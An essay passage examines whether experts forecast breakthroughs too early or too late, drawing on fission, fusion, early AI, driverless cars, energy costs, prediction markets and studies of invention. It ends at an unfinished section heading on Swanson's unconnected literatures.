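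In 1933 nobody could say which experiment would make atomic energy possible, or whether any would, so any date was a guess. By the end of January 1939, after the discovery of fission, physicists at several American laboratories knew they next had to find out whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits, and how many. They also knew how to measure this, so a forecaster could tell how soon the answer would come, even without knowing what it would be.

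### The multiplication factor

The number of neutrons mattered because small differences compound. Let k, the multiplication factor, be the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If n neutrons start the chain, then after g generations there are

n × k^g

neutrons. With k = 2, one neutron becomes about a thousand after ten generations and a million after twenty, the example that the physicist Edward Teller gives in an interview at Web of Stories.

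In natural uranium k is nowhere near 2, because most neutrons never split anything. *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter of the American government's official account of the bomb project, gives four possible fates for a neutron. It can escape from the pile, or be lost to uranium that absorbs it without splitting, or be lost to impurities, or cause a fission. Each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons, so k is 2.5 times the share of neutrons that meet the last fate. The chain breaks even when that share is 40%. Starting with 1,000 neutrons:

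| Share of neutrons that cause fission | k | After 100 generations | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 0.975 | about 80 | none |
| 40% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 41% | 1.025 | about 11,800 | about 230 million |

A difference of two neutrons in every hundred separates a pile whose chain reaction dies out from one whose reaction keeps growing unless operators control it. They have time to do so because a few of the neutrons are released late, which slows the growth.

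The first measurements of the number of neutrons released per fission varied widely. In the spring of 1939, the teams in New York and Paris put it at 2 and 3.5, respectively. To sustain a chain reaction, half of all neutrons would have to cause another fission if the number were 2, but only 29% if it were 3.5.

Much then depended on the moderator, a light material mixed with the uranium to slow the neutrons down. Slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, while the common form, uranium-238, absorbs many neutrons at intermediate speeds. Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson first tried water, and believed it would work until George Placzek, a visiting physicist, pointed out that water absorbs neutrons too, and that if they used less of it, the uranium would absorb more. A French experiment later suggested to Szilard that uranium and water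 came very close to a chain reaction without reaching it.

In July 1939 Szilard calculated that graphite, a form of carbon, should do better. Fermi had also considered carbon and found that it would work only if it absorbed extremely few neutrons. Carbon does absorb very few, but ordinary graphite contains traces of boron, which absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily. Five boron atoms per million carbon atoms double the absorption. Ordinary graphite could therefore keep k below 1 in a pile that would have worked with purer graphite, even if its builders understood the physics well.

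In 1939, nobody had yet made graphite and uranium of the necessary purity in quantity. Making them required money but no new discovery. Szilard asked a chemical company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, and it refused. The government promised $6,000 in October 1939, and the money arrived the following spring. By Szilard's account, no American experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium was under way between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. Fermi's team then tested dozens of piles, first at Columbia and then in Chicago, before one worked.

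The first reactor came four years after the discovery of fission, and nine years and three months after Rutherford's speech. To predict the reactor, a forecaster who knew every ingredient in early 1939 would also have had to foresee the funding, most of which came because of the war.

Forecasts made in 1939 often put nuclear weapons too far in the future. Badash and colleagues conclude that nuclear physicists that year thought a bomb was a job for the next generation, if anyone could make one at all. Bohr argued in April that separating enough uranium-235 "would take the entire efforts of a country", so he thought it would not happen. He was not far wrong about the effort, since the American project cost two billion dollars. In January 1939, Szilard expected bombs but wrongly doubted that nuclear power would ever be profitable.

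The novelist H. G. Wells, an outsider, did better on the date than most of the experts. His book *The World Set Free* (1914) describes a war with atomic bombs in 1956, eleven years after the real ones fell. But Wells was writing fiction, and people remember it because it came close. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, also an outsider, expected in 1924 that people would reach the Moon before they could release useful atomic energy.

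### Fermi's 10%

Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in the weeks between the discovery of fission and the measurement of the neutrons it releases. He had already raised the idea at a meeting in Washington in late January 1939. Szilard wanted physicists to keep it secret from Germany, and asked Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, to tell him so. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him what he meant, he said there was a remote possibility that uranium released neutrons when it split and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked for a number, and when Fermi said 10%, Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it.

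The story comes from Szilard's recollection some twenty years later, and it is unclear what the 10% covered. If Fermi meant only that uranium would release neutrons, Szilard and Walter Zinn observed them within about a month, on 3 March, and Fermi soon confirmed the result with his own experiment. If he meant a working chain reaction, he may have thought the neutrons alone were more likely. For example, a 30% chance of enough neutrons and a one-in-three chance of then making the chain reaction work would give 10%.

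Yudkowsky treats the number as a mistake in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, where he uses the conversation as an example of someone underestimating a supposedly small chance of an enormous effect. A physical argument supports him, and Szilard made it as soon as he heard about fission. Heavy nuclei hold more neutrons for each proton than lighter ones do. Uranium-235 has 144 neutrons after absorbing one. Barium and krypton together have the same number of protons as uranium, but their most common stable forms hold only 130 neutrons, so the fragments start with about fourteen too many. Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley, had at first claimed to have proved that fission was impossible, but within minutes of seeing the evidence he suggested that neutrons should come out as well.

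The argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because a fragment can also lose its excess neutrons by turning them into protons. Physicists already knew this slower process as beta decay, and most of the fourteen surplus neutrons do change this way. When a colleague in Copenhagen suggested a chain reaction, Frisch thought that the existence of uranium deposits counted against it, presumably because they would have blown up already. This was weak evidence, since ore is very different from a reactor, but a good physicist found it convincing at the time. Fermi's 10% looks too low for someone who had considered the surplus neutrons, though not absurdly low.

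*Failures in technology forecasting?* suggests that Fermi may have been well calibrated, and that the chain reaction was the one case in ten. If things he called 10% likely really happened half the time, a chain reaction would have been five times as probable as if he were well calibrated. Its success would therefore be moderate evidence against him if somebody had picked this forecast at random. But people retell the conversation because of how it turned out, and this selection effect removes most of that evidence. One commenter thinks the exact figure doesn't matter, because Fermi thought a chain reaction was probably impossible less than four years before he built one. On this view, he must have lacked most of the information he needed, which shows how hard such forecasts are. This is a fair argument that such forecasts are unreliable, but it doesn't show that experts usually expect breakthroughs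 later than they come.

The clearest failure in the story was poor communication. Few people who hear "remote possibility" think of 10%, and even fewer would infer it from "Nuts!" Another objection in the comments is that a sound estimate does little good if the expert's wording gives listeners the wrong one. Aird replied that the remedy is to ask for a number, as Rabi did, although experts may refuse to give one.

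In Szilard's account, he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, and they disagreed less about the odds than about what being conservative meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions. The measurement was cheap enough to be worth making whichever man was right about the odds. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium, and had his answer about a month after the conversation in Fermi's office.

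## Technologies that experts expected too soon

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He noted that Fermi's pile was less than fifteen years old, and predicted that somebody would find a way to release fusion energy under control "within the next two decades" (quoted in *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*). Fission had arrived earlier than physicists expected, but they are still waiting for fusion. The founders of artificial intelligence and the makers of driverless cars also predicted dates that proved too early.

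### Fusion power since 1955

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. By 1955 physicists had the theory and the fuel, and the hydrogen bomb had proved that the reaction worked. They lacked a way to hold the fuel. Nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, and a gas hot enough for that, called a plasma, cools when it touches a wall. The British engineer John Lawson worked out in 1955 how well a machine must hold its plasma. In the form physicists now use for deuterium and tritium, his condition is roughly

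n × T × τ > 3 × 10²¹

Here n is the number of nuclei per cubic metre, T is the temperature in thousands of electronvolts, and τ is the time in seconds the plasma takes to lose its heat. At 150 million degrees, T is about 13, so a plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre has to keep its heat for more than two seconds.

In January 1958, the builders of ZETA, a ring-shaped British machine that held plasma for a few thousandths of a second, announced that it was giving off neutrons, as fusion does. John Cockcroft, the physicist who ran the research centre at Harwell, told reporters he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion reactions, according to ITER's *Sixty years ago*. Most newspapers promised electricity within twenty years, as Pease (2008) recalls in *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'*. Harwell withdrew the claim within months. Electric fields in the unstable plasma had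 accelerated a few nuclei, which produced the neutrons, so the neutrons did not show that the plasma as a whole was hot enough for fusion. The foreword to Hendry and Lawson's *Fusion research in the UK 1945-1960* attributes the mistake to excitement that "overrode the judgement" of those involved. Cockcroft's single miss at 90% is no stronger evidence of bad forecasting than Fermi's 10% estimate for something that did happen, but Cockcroft's number, unlike Fermi's, immediately made headlines.

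Later forecasts of fusion power moved the date back. In 1968 Science News ran the headline "Power within 30 years" and reported that a researcher thought full-scale development could begin within five years (reprinted in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*). In ERDA's *Fusion Power Program Plan* (1976), American government planners more cautiously expected a demonstration reactor to start up between 1993 and 2005, depending on funding and progress. They worked out in detail a case that ended in 1998, and put the cost at about $15 billion.

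The planners did not get the money. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion, in that year's prices, of the $36 billion that the 1976 estimate implied for the whole path to a demonstration reactor. In 1995 Congress gave the programme 40% less than the Department of Energy had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. The planners can therefore say that nobody ever tested their forecast. That defence would be fair if they had known everything the money needed to buy, but at the time *Fusion*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, called it premature to assume that researchers had identified all the problems.

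The National Ignition Facility in California takes another route to fusion, compressing a pellet of fuel with lasers. In 2010 its director, Ed Moses, promised "clean fusion power this decade", according to Long Now's *A fusion breakthrough a lesson on the pace of progress*. The facility had aimed to reach ignition, the point at which a pellet releases more energy than the lasers deliver to it, by 2012. It did so on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

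That was a breakthrough, but a long way from a power station. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot. A power station turns perhaps 40% of its heat into electricity, so the shot would have returned

0.4 × 3.15 ÷ 300 ≈ 0.4%

of the electricity that went in. By 2025 the facility had reached 8.6 megajoules, which raises the figure to about 1%. It also fires about once a day, where a power station would need several shots a second. Engineers still need efficient, fast-firing lasers and cheap pellets, or else a magnetic machine that holds its plasma long enough. Either kind of plant has to make its own tritium and survive years of neutrons. ITER, the international magnetic reactor under construction in France, plans to begin experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. No fusion plant supplies a grid in 2026.

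Whether Bhabha was wrong depends on what he meant. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, argues that he was right "in some sense", because within twenty years physicists had confined a plasma at over ten million degrees and detected neutrons from it. But their machines consumed far more energy than they released. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported in 1955 that he expected useful electric power by 1975 and considered that estimate conservative. If that is what he meant, his forecast was at least half a century too early.

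### Early artificial intelligence

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell had written some of the first programs that reasoned, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually attribute it to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to a 1960 essay.

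Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage has people keeping a comparative advantage in flexible work such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs they do relatively best even if machines could do every job, so the passage doesn't make the forecast right. Simon explicitly separated what machines would be able to do from what it would pay to have them do. He did well on the second question. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, finds that the essay's predictions about the division of labour "hold up remarkably well".

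Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and later called the quotation made up. Darrach is not a reliable witness, because he described watching the robot Shakey roam the corridors, but Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said that the team was changing computers at the time and never demonstrated anything for him. The 1970 quotation is therefore too doubtful to use as evidence, but the 1967 forecast is enough to show that Minsky expected the technology too soon.

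These researchers had programs that outperformed people at some tasks. Arthur Samuel's draughts program had learned to play far better than Samuel. Another program, DENDRAL, identified some organic compounds better than chemists with doctorates. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) gives an example in which 11,428,365 molecular structures fit a chemical formula. DENDRAL used its stored knowledge of chemistry and one kind of measurement to narrow them to 22,366, then used a second kind of measurement to narrow those to one.

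Successes like this made general intelligence look close. Many early researchers also believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding thought in general, and that psychologists would work out how people think within a few years. In 1961, Minsky even thought it possible, though unlikely, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than the IBM 704.

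Computing power was therefore one thing missing, but faster computers alone would not have been enough. A program that considers 30 moves at each step has to examine 30^d sequences to look d steps ahead, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two steps further. Michie called this "combinatorial explosion" the natural enemy of AI researchers. DENDRAL avoided it because people had written the relevant chemistry into the program, but they would have had to do the same for every new subject. Shakey understood about 100 words of English, and Darrach reported that no program could yet learn by reading a book. There was also little digital text to learn from, and nobody had a good method for training large neural networks, which now learn from trillions of words.

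Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, reasoned carefully but still expected intelligent systems too soon. He listed seven abilities that such a system needs, among them planning, recovering from mistakes and learning general lessons from experience. Each already existed in some experimental program, and he concluded that complete working models, at the most primitive level, "now seem not very far off". He also admitted that learning general lessons was central to intelligence and was the ability researchers understood least. Listing abilities that already exist in some form can hide the fact that one of them requires most of the work.

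Michie also reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, and they were much less confident than Simon. Muehlhauser gives the split for a computer with adult human intelligence:

| Expected wait | Share of respondents | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | none |

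When AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* discussed the poll, only the first group's predictions had been proven wrong. The second group's last date has since passed, so 59% of respondents predicted dates that were too early. The largest group may still prove right.

Others doubted the optimists at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple job of its own, and that such a machine might be very hard to invent. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, responded to Minsky's bets about the IBM 704 by asking, "Will I live so long?" The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges his criticisms largely correct. Most early AI papers gave no dates at all. The famous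 forecasts thus come from a few eminent optimists, and people remember them because they failed. The flight stories show the same selection effect, except that the forecasts people remember were too pessimistic.

By 2006, expectations had fallen. At a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, organisers asked how soon, at the earliest, machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that 41% of the 123 respondents said more than fifty years, another 41% said never, and only nine people said 25 years or less. If such a machine arrives before 2056, most of these respondents will have been too pessimistic, even though the previous generation's forecasts had been far too early.

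### Driverless cars and radiology

Car companies expected driverless cars too soon, while economists made the opposite mistake. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that a driver turning left across traffic has to weigh too much at once for a program to copy, and they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the manoeuvre. *The Future of Employment* contrasts this with Google's announcement, six years later, that it had made several Toyota Priuses fully autonomous. Levy and Murnane had a point about the rules, since much of the later progress came from systems that learned from examples, but the first demonstration came sooner than they expected.

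The companies then promised a product:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford closed its driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
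| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by that date |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020, and began a small service in 2025 |

Brin was only about three years early, but the service that arrived was one company's and covered only parts of one city. By September 2026 Waymo's service had reached 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports from state data that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, about 357,000 a week, and that its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. The fleet is still small, at more than 3,600 cars by Bloomberg's estimates for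 each city, cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Musk expected a million six years earlier.

Part of the delay comes from how rarely people crash. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company whose cars have killed nobody needs N miles such that

e^(−N / 100 million) = 0.05,

which makes N about 300 million. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take nearly fourteen years to cover that distance. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes and from simulation, but a car can manage an impressive demonstration drive long before anyone knows whether it is safe enough to sell rides in.

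Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that these networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both dates have now passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

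The narrower forecast, about reading scans, was more accurate. Programs now match specialists at finding some conditions in some kinds of scan, and American regulators have approved hundreds of them. But Hinton, an expert in the technology and not in radiology, misjudged what the job involves. A radiologist also decides which scans a patient needs, talks to other doctors, performs procedures and answers for mistakes.

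### What separates these cases from flight and fission

The forecasts about flight and the chain reaction concerned a first demonstration, while most of those about fusion and driverless cars concerned something people could buy. Flight and fission were also slow to become products. Fermi's pile produced half a watt on its first day, and the first nuclear power station to supply a grid opened in the Soviet Union eleven and a half years later. The Wrights' longest flight in 1903 lasted less than a minute, and air travel took decades to become ordinary. An expert who predicted that neither technology would be useful within ten years would have been nearly right, even if that expert had wrongly dismissed the breakthroughs themselves.

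A product also tends to need more pieces. Suppose it needs ten, and each has an 80% chance of being ready within ten years. If the pieces are independent, the chance that all ten are ready is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A forecaster who checks each piece separately will find that it is likely to be ready in time, and may still give a date for the product that is far too early.

The forecasters also had different interests. Newcomb and Kelvin were not selling aeroplanes, whereas Moses, Musk and the fusion planners all needed money or customers for what they were forecasting. Promoters have reasons to name an early date, apart from the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. The dates that heads of AI companies give today call for caution for the same reason. But interest explains only some of the errors. Hinton was not selling radiology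 software, and Langley and Chanute promoted flight but were right about it.

The forecasts about chess, laser ignition and human-level AI all concerned first demonstrations, not products. Even so, chess and ignition came later than forecast, and Simon's and Minsky's dates for human-level AI passed without it. The difference between demonstration and product therefore doesn't explain these errors. How much people still didn't understand matters more. In 1901 Wilbur Wright could name the main remaining problem and test a solution on the next windy day. Michie could also name the main problem in his field, but nobody knew how to make a machine learn general lessons from experience.

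These cases show that experts do not always predict breakthroughs too late. They do not settle whether experts are late more often than early, because people remember the forecasts about fusion and Simon's forecasts for being too early, just as they remember Newcomb's for being too late. Expert forecasts are unreliable, with errors of decades in both directions. Experts also sometimes dismiss the prospect of a first demonstration when few pieces are missing, especially if they are not doing the work themselves, as Newcomb did with flight and Levy and Murnane did with driving. That is a reason to distrust a confident "never", but not a general reason to move an expert's date earlier.

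## Wider samples of technology forecasts and inventions

A few researchers have collected technology forecasts without regard to how they turned out, and scored all of them. Others have started from finished inventions and worked out when their ingredients first became available. This bears on the separate claim that experts predict breakthroughs too late because they overlook what already exists.

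### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, counts the book among the most famous and respected works of its kind. In a 2002 assessment of the list, Richard Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications had come true by 2000, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

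Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti published a similar exercise in 2018 on military technology. They used forecasts from the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, about what armies would have by 2020. Expert assessors rated these forecasts as quite accurate overall. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than forecasts about technologies with physical effects.

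Neither study can detect forecasts that were too late. If someone predicts a device "by 2000" and it appears in 1975, the forecast counts as correct, even if the forecaster expected the device in 1999. It counts as wrong only if the device appears after 2000 or never, so every recorded error is a forecast that was too early. Both studies also leave out breakthroughs that nobody forecast. Albright's result still shows overconfidence in one direction, because even if "very likely" meant only 70%, far too few of the innovations outside computing arrived on time.

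*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), by Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and colleagues, measured how early or late old forecasts were by comparing their dates with the dates when the events happened. Mullins, of the consultancy The Tauri Group, had described the work at greater length in a 2012 report for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) explains that the method and the time horizon mattered more than most other features of a forecast, and that extrapolating trends gave better dates than asking for opinions. Experts' forecasts had the largest share of events that eventually happened, so experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when.

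Fye and colleagues also found that the forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it. Of all the historical studies, this one comes closest to directly testing whether experts usually predict events later than they happen. If the team counted only events that had happened, including the rest would tip the balance towards forecasts that were too early, because a forecast is also too early when its date passes without the event.

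It is unclear how reliable this finding is. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence about forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that very little can be learned from past exercises. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a chess computer would qualify. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Few had much reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check their accuracy. There is usually no simple baseline for comparison, such as a poll of educated laypeople at the time, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

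Muehlhauser was also dissatisfied with a follow-up study of long-range forecasts that he had commissioned from Mullins, published in 2018. He explains in a footnote that the study treats every forecast as a claim that an event will first occur in about a certain year, which produces odd results. One forecast in its collection, from 1972, put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual level that year was about 370, so the forecast was less than 3% too high. Under the study's method, however, it was about five years early, because carbon dioxide did not reach 380 until about 2005. Muehlhauser, at Open Philanthropy, advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

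Many of the forecasts in that collection are about quantities that were already growing, such as population, rather than first demonstrations. But they weren't chosen for being embarrassing, so an even split between late and early among them is better evidence than the stories about Lord Kelvin.

### Energy costs

Experts on energy have been late in a more consistent way. Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took forecasts made over roughly the previous decade for what six energy technologies would cost in 2019, and compared them with the actual costs. Some forecasts came from experts, who gave a middle estimate and a range. Others came from simple models that extend past data, using either Moore's law, by which costs fall at a steady rate over time, or Wright's law, by which they fall by a fixed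 percentage each time the total ever produced doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − r)ⁿ

where r is the percentage saved per doubling.

Meng and colleagues checked whether each forecast's range from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the true cost, as a well-calibrated range does nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it for five of the six technologies. But both models and experts mostly forecast costs that were too high. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the work, reports that the median forecasts were above the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Costs had fallen faster than either the experts or the historical trends implied.

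Six technologies are not many. If each median were equally likely to fall above or below the true cost, and the six were independent, five or more would fall above it with probability

(6 + 1) ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 11%.

The declines in energy technology costs were not independent. Meng and colleagues think that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once, which would push several costs down together. Their senior author, Laura Diaz Anadon, warns that the results cover one period and a group of related technologies.

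Batteries show how large such an error can be. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts related to electric trucks, which together pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices reached that level in 2024. The forecasts disagreed widely with one another, but as a group they were about 26 years late. The authors prefer Wright's law, because past battery prices closely fit a fall of 28% per doubling. Four more doublings would take $100 to

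100 × 0.72⁴ ≈ $27,

the price they expect in 2050.

The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, although solar power's costs have already fallen that fast. Experts may give more useful answers to a different kind of question. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes how Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much builders had to customise it for each site. They then estimated rates of cost reduction from the answers by comparing the technology with older ones. For solar and wind power, whose later costs were known, their ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of the actual costs. The experts apparently understood the technologies well enough, but made their mistakes when converting that knowledge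 into cost forecasts.

The energy studies cover how fast solar panels and batteries would get cheaper, decades after they first existed, and not breakthroughs as such. They support the narrower claim that experts can expect progress later than it comes when a technology is already improving steadily, especially if they expect the trend to slow down. There are exceptions even in energy, as participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament expected more progress in climate technology than there was.

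### A million forecasts on prediction platforms

The largest sample points the other way. *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer and colleagues, *PNAS*, October 2026) analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, websites where people bet or compete on future events. The forecasts cover ten years and twelve subjects, with horizons from hours to years. Overall, they were very well calibrated.

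Technology was one of the exceptions. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the chance of events in technology, military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated it for elections. On questions that ask whether something will happen by a deadline, this means the crowd tended to expect technology events too soon.

The team used only resolved questions, which leaves out long-range questions that are still open because the event has not happened. This omission should make forecasters look too pessimistic, but the platforms' technology forecasts still came out too optimistic.

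But this crowd is made up of bettors and hobbyists, with some specialists among them, and a "technology event" may be a product launch rather than a breakthrough, so their record is weak evidence on whether specialists lag behind outsiders. Biases on these sites also have more than one cause. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that errors on Kalshi depend on the subject, the time left, the combination of the two, and the size of the trades.

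Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. He prefers the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In a sport without draws, a market that gives every team 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. One that names a winner with certainty and is wrong once in a hundred matches scores 0.01, though its calibration is slightly worse. The platforms do better than the market that always says 50%. NEWSru.co.il notes that their accuracy rises as the event approaches, mainly because participants get better at separating what will happen from what won't.

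These samples don't support the idea that technology forecasts are usually too late. Fye and colleagues found that the errors were balanced between early and late, while the energy forecasts were too late and those on the platforms were too early. There is less evidence on breakthroughs than on costs or product launches, and anyone applying a general correction to an expert's date would first have to decide which of these samples the forecast resembles.

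### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Experts could still overlook existing ingredients, even if other mistakes cancel the effect on the dates they forecast. Two American studies from the 1960s counted the ingredients used in innovations and recorded when each ingredient appeared.

The Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight to find out whether its spending on research paid off. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson described the project in *Science* in 1967. Teams of engineers and scientists took 20 weapons systems and identified the advances that had made each one better than its predecessor. They found about 700 advances, or some 35 per system, and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, about two advances, came from research that had no practical aim. The typical weapon improved because many modest advances worked well together, not because of one great discovery.

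The teams in Project Hindsight had mostly stopped at about 1945, which left out older science such as the discovery of the neutron. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored a study that looked further back. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES), which the IIT Research Institute published in 1968, traced five innovations back about fifty years: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in electronics) and matrix isolation (a chemical technique for trapping unstable molecules). It identified 341 key events. About 70% were research done without the eventual use in mind, 20% were research with a practical mission, and 10% were development.

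The two studies nearly contradict each other on the value of basic research, and each study's conclusion suited its sponsor. They differ largely because the researchers looked back over different periods and counted different things. The number of ingredients found in an invention depends on where researchers decide to stop looking.

The dates in TRACES are more useful here. Research without a practical mission was most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before. Since such research made up 70% of the events, at least

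0.9 × 0.7 = 63%

of all the key events had already happened with a decade to go. The average time from the first conception of the innovation to its demonstration was nine years. The mission-oriented research and the development, by contrast, clustered in the last decade.

These figures strongly support the view that experts overlook existing ingredients. Ten years before a typical innovation in this sample, nearly all of the basic science had been published. The remaining work was much like the Wrights' between 1901 and 1903 or Fermi's between 1939 and 1942. People deliberately produced the measurements, materials and designs they now knew they needed. But the sample contains only five innovations, and the investigators chose successes.

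### Simultaneous invention

If the ingredients of an invention are widely available, several people should sometimes arrive at it independently. The sociologist William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), including calculus, developed by Newton and Leibniz, and natural selection, proposed by Darwin and Wallace. They argued that once a culture has the necessary elements and enough able people, the invention will come regardless of who makes it.

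Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 cases in more detail. The discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the cases, and ten years or more apart in about a third. The long gaps are stronger evidence for the claim about overlooked ingredients. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and three botanists arrived at similar results in 1900. What Mendel needed had been available for at least 34 years by then, but specialists had overlooked both his paper and the possibility of making the discovery themselves.

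"Inevitable" is too strong, as the historian Derek de Solla Price showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 ripe apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one at random. The chance that exactly k men reach for a given apple is close to

e⁻¹ ÷ k!

and the numbers come out remarkably like Merton's:

| People who make the same discovery | Price's apples, out of 1,000 | Cases that Merton counted |
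|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | cannot be counted |
| One | 368 | not included |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

The excess in the last row suggests that some discoveries are much easier to reach than others. In Price's model, all the apples are ripe from the start, and more than a third of them stay on the tree. The fit doesn't prove that science works this way, since other models would give similar counts, but it does show that simultaneous invention can be common even when a large share of possible discoveries haven't been made yet. An observer who correctly saw that an invention was ripe would still not know whether someone was about to make it.

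### Swanson's unconnected literatures

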